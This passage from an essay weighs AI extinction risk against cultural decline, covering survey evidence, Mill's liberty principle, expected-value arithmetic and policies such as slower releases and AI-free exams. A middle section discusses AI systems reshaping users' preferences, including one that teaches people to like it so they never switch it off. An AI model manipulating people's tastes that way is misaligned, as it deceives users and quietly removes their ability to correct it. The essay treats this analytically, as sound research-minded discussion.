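Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from other problems with AI. In survey experiments with about 10,800 people, published in 2025, they found that reading about catastrophic risks from AI made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not ask about culture, and talk of extinction could still displace other concerns in newspapers, where space is limited. But the results give some reason to think that people can worry about more than one kind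 of risk at once.

LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, is suspicious of the motives behind the warnings. If AI companies persuade governments that their products might end the world, they may get regulations that they can afford to follow and new competitors can't. This is a good reason to look closely at any rules the companies propose. But a profit motive is weak evidence about whether the warnings are true, since a company can profit from a true warning, and it does not explain the warning from Coxon, who left his job.

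### Whether adults may choose their own culture

Most of these critics agree that a life without judgement or memory would be worse. Someone who liked the sound of it might ask what business it is of theirs. The case for leaving people alone starts from a principle that John Stuart Mill defended in *On Liberty* (1859), that society may interfere with an adult's choices only to prevent harm to others:

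1. Adults may decide how to live, and this includes what they read, sing and bother to learn.
2. A person who lets a chatbot write her letters harms nobody else.
3. Most people's idea of a healthy culture is close to the one they grew up in, so their sense of loss is weak evidence that anything valuable is going.
4. So the critics may try to persuade her, but they should not try to stop her.

The history of Cornish gives this argument some support. A visitor who had told families to keep the language for the sake of civilisation would have been asking poor people to make sacrifices for something he would enjoy. Critics of AI are often writers and academics, whose own work AI threatens. This probably affects what they notice, though it does not make them wrong.

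The second step is the weakest, because people share a culture. The last few families who spoke Cornish at home stopped partly because they preferred English, but also because they had fewer and fewer people to speak Cornish to, and each family that switched made it less useful to the rest. Similarly, a student may want to write her own essays but not want to be the only one who does. Sensible individual choices can lead to a result that most people would have voted against, and helping them get what they would have chosen together is not paternalism.

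Children are another difficulty, because Mill said his principle did not apply to them and they will inherit whatever their parents keep up. An adult who stops singing still knows the songs, but her daughter may never get the chance to decide whether they are worth learning.

The third step is right about feelings but less so about evidence. Nostalgia might explain why an old doctor disliked AI, but it would not explain why pupils with an ordinary chatbot did worse in their exam.

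Communities can also choose without outsiders telling them what is good for them. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* uses "Amistics", a word from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves* (2015), for the choices that cultures make about which technologies to accept. Stephenson named it after the Amish, who ask whether a device, even a pair of roller skates, would fit their rule of life or undermine it. The way the Amish decide is a better model for others than the particular decisions they reach. But someone who wants a tractor in an Amish village has to give way or leave, so choosing together still leaves a conflict between the group and the individual, though the people on each side at least know one another.

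The argument for free choice is strongest against bans on what adults do in private, and much weaker against a school's decision to set handwritten exams or a town's vote to keep a human judge.

### When AI shapes what people want

Free choice is also a weaker safeguard if the thing people are choosing has helped form their tastes. This is also a problem for AI *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want or what is good for them. Developers can't look up what is good for people, so they mostly use evidence of their preferences, such as what they click on, buy or rate highly. That works reasonably well as long as those preferences don't come from the system itself. If a restaurant learns that I like fish and serves me fish, my pleasure is evidence that it has served me well. But if it put something in the water that made me like whatever was cheapest, my pleasure would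 be very weak evidence of that.

In a hypothetical example, a listener called Ana rates folk songs 8 out of 10 and machine-made pop 5 in January. Folk costs her music service more, so it mostly plays her pop. By December she has got used to it and rates pop 8 and folk 4. If the service measures how much she likes what she hears, playing her pop in December scores as well as playing her folk would have in January. By her old tastes, she is worse off because she hears music worth 5 instead of 8, but by her new tastes she is better off because pop is worth 8 and folk only 4. The ratings can't be used to decide which judgement is right, because the service changed the tastes they measure.

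In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that systems trained to get clicks could change people's preferences without anyone intending it, because people with predictable tastes are easier to please. The philosopher Jon Elster had discussed an older form of the problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). People often stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The difference with AI is that the system may learn which options to put out of reach to change what people want.

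Not every influence on taste is bad. Parents teach children to like vegetables, and a good teacher makes pupils want to read books they would never have picked up. But even if Ana knew how the service influenced her, her approval might not show that the influence was acceptable. She might approve in December and not in January, and if the service can change her taste in music, it may also be able to change what she approves of. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change and found that each either allowed influence that people would not want or made the AI too cautious to be much use.

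This also complicates the idea of perfectly safe AI. People might never want to switch a system off, even though they could at any time, because it had taught them to like what it did. The system would be controllable, reliable, free from misuse and doing exactly what they asked. Whether this counts as a failure of safety or a loss of culture is partly a matter of definition, but alignment researchers could not fix it by following people's wishes more closely. They would need some idea of which wishes are a person's own, which is a question about how people learn from one another.

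The danger should not be exaggerated. People have always got their tastes from others, and radio stations, churches and older brothers had their own reasons for what they promoted. A listener with several sources can compare them. Ana would be more vulnerable if the same system chose her music, suggested friends and advised her on whether to worry about its influence.

### Weighing the two dangers

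Someone with limited money, or a government with limited attention, may have to choose between working on safety and working on culture. The usual method is to multiply the probability of each loss by its size. Suppose the whole value of humanity's future is 1, and AI brings a 5% chance of losing all of it. The expected loss is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Suppose there is also a 30% chance of a lasting cultural decline that would destroy one sixth of that value. The expected loss from this decline is also 0.05 (0.30 × 1/6).

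These numbers are invented, but they show that the smaller disaster can matter as much as the larger one if it is six times as likely. If Coxon's 10% were right, the cultural decline would have to be twice as likely or twice as bad to matter as much as extinction. If the decline destroyed a sixtieth of all value instead of a sixth, extinction would matter ten times as much. Nobody knows how to measure that fraction, so the answer depends mostly on a made-up number, and the 5% is not much better supported.

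The sum also treats the two dangers as independent, when one may make the other more likely. People who cannot follow an argument about AI are less likely to notice that something is going wrong. Suppose that a cultural decline doubled the chance of extinction, from 5% to 10%. With a 30% chance of decline, the overall chance of extinction would be 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% = 6.5%. Preventing the decline would then lower the risk of extinction by 1.5 percentage points, which would matter even to someone who did not value culture for its own sake.

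Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, gives a reason to take this link seriously. A *New York Times* editorial argued that societies can restrain a dangerous invention once they decide to. Mudd replies that they first have to recognise the danger, which is hard. The philosopher Günther Anders, writing after Hiroshima, called this difficulty the "Promethean gap". People can build things whose effects they cannot imagine. They can picture one dead child but not the end of humanity, so they can repeat the figure of 10% without feeling much.

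This is partly a reason to calculate the total, because how well people can picture 0.05 doesn't change its size. But a single total for "value" also hides differences that don't depend on what people can imagine. Killing everyone would wrong each person killed, and an equal gain in cultural value can't cancel that wrong. A cultural decline might be reversible, as the loss of Cornish partly was, or it might fall mostly on small peoples who did nothing to cause it. A single total also assumes that people already agree on what is valuable, which Hendrycks's utilitarians and a Welsh poet clearly don't.

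The calculation at least shows that a person can think extinction is much worse than cultural decline and still have good reason to spend something on both.

### Measures that help with both, or with only one

Much of the time people will not have to choose between them, because some measures help with both.

| Measure | Safety | Culture |
|---|---|---|
| Slower release of new models | Time to test them | Time for schools, courts and professions to adapt |
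| Public decisions about where to use AI | More people asking awkward questions | People keep some say over how they live |
| Outside testing, and limits on help with hacking or weapons | Fewer accidents and attacks | Almost nothing |
| Teaching and exams without AI | A little, if it leaves people able to check a machine's work | Learners get the practice |
| Labels on machine-made work | A little, against fakes | Audiences can tell what they are praising |

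A slower pace has the widest support. Leo says it need not mean opposing progress, and LaBossiere notes that by September 2026 some leaders of AI companies were asking for it too. But people who want it for different reasons will want it to end at different times. A safety researcher could be satisfied once a model had passed her tests, but the teacher's problem would then get worse, because the model could go into every classroom. A pause also does nothing about the models people already have, which can write school essays. Patients may also have to wait longer for drugs that AI could help to find.

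AI-free teaching is cheaper, and schools can start without waiting for a treaty. It would preserve skills that machines have made unnecessary, provided that pupils see some point in them, but it would not prevent cyberattacks. Labelling AI-generated work is a weaker measure. The streaming company Deezer began to label AI-generated albums in 2025, which helps only listeners who care whether people made the music. It is also hard to decide how to label a song that a person wrote and a machine rewrote.

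Preventing the misuse of AI sometimes conflicts with protecting cultural diversity. The easiest way to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is to have a few companies build it under close supervision. But communities such as Te Hiku's Māori speakers need models that they can train and correct themselves, and writing would probably grow more alike if everyone used the same two or three systems. Governments could restrict only the most powerful models, since small speech recognisers wouldn't help a terrorist. This would meet both aims only as long as the small models were good enough to be worth using.

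Privacy is another example. A company that reads its users' conversations is more likely to catch someone planning an attack. But people also use those conversations to try out half-formed opinions and bad first drafts, and they may do this less if they think somebody is reading them.

The conflict between safety and preserving human skill is most difficult in work where mistakes can kill people. If an AI system becomes clearly better than doctors at reading scans, letting it decide would be safer, but doctors could lose the skill if they stopped deciding. A hospital could have trainees practise on old scans whose results are already known, without putting patients at risk, but it would have to pay them for hours of work that no patient needed.
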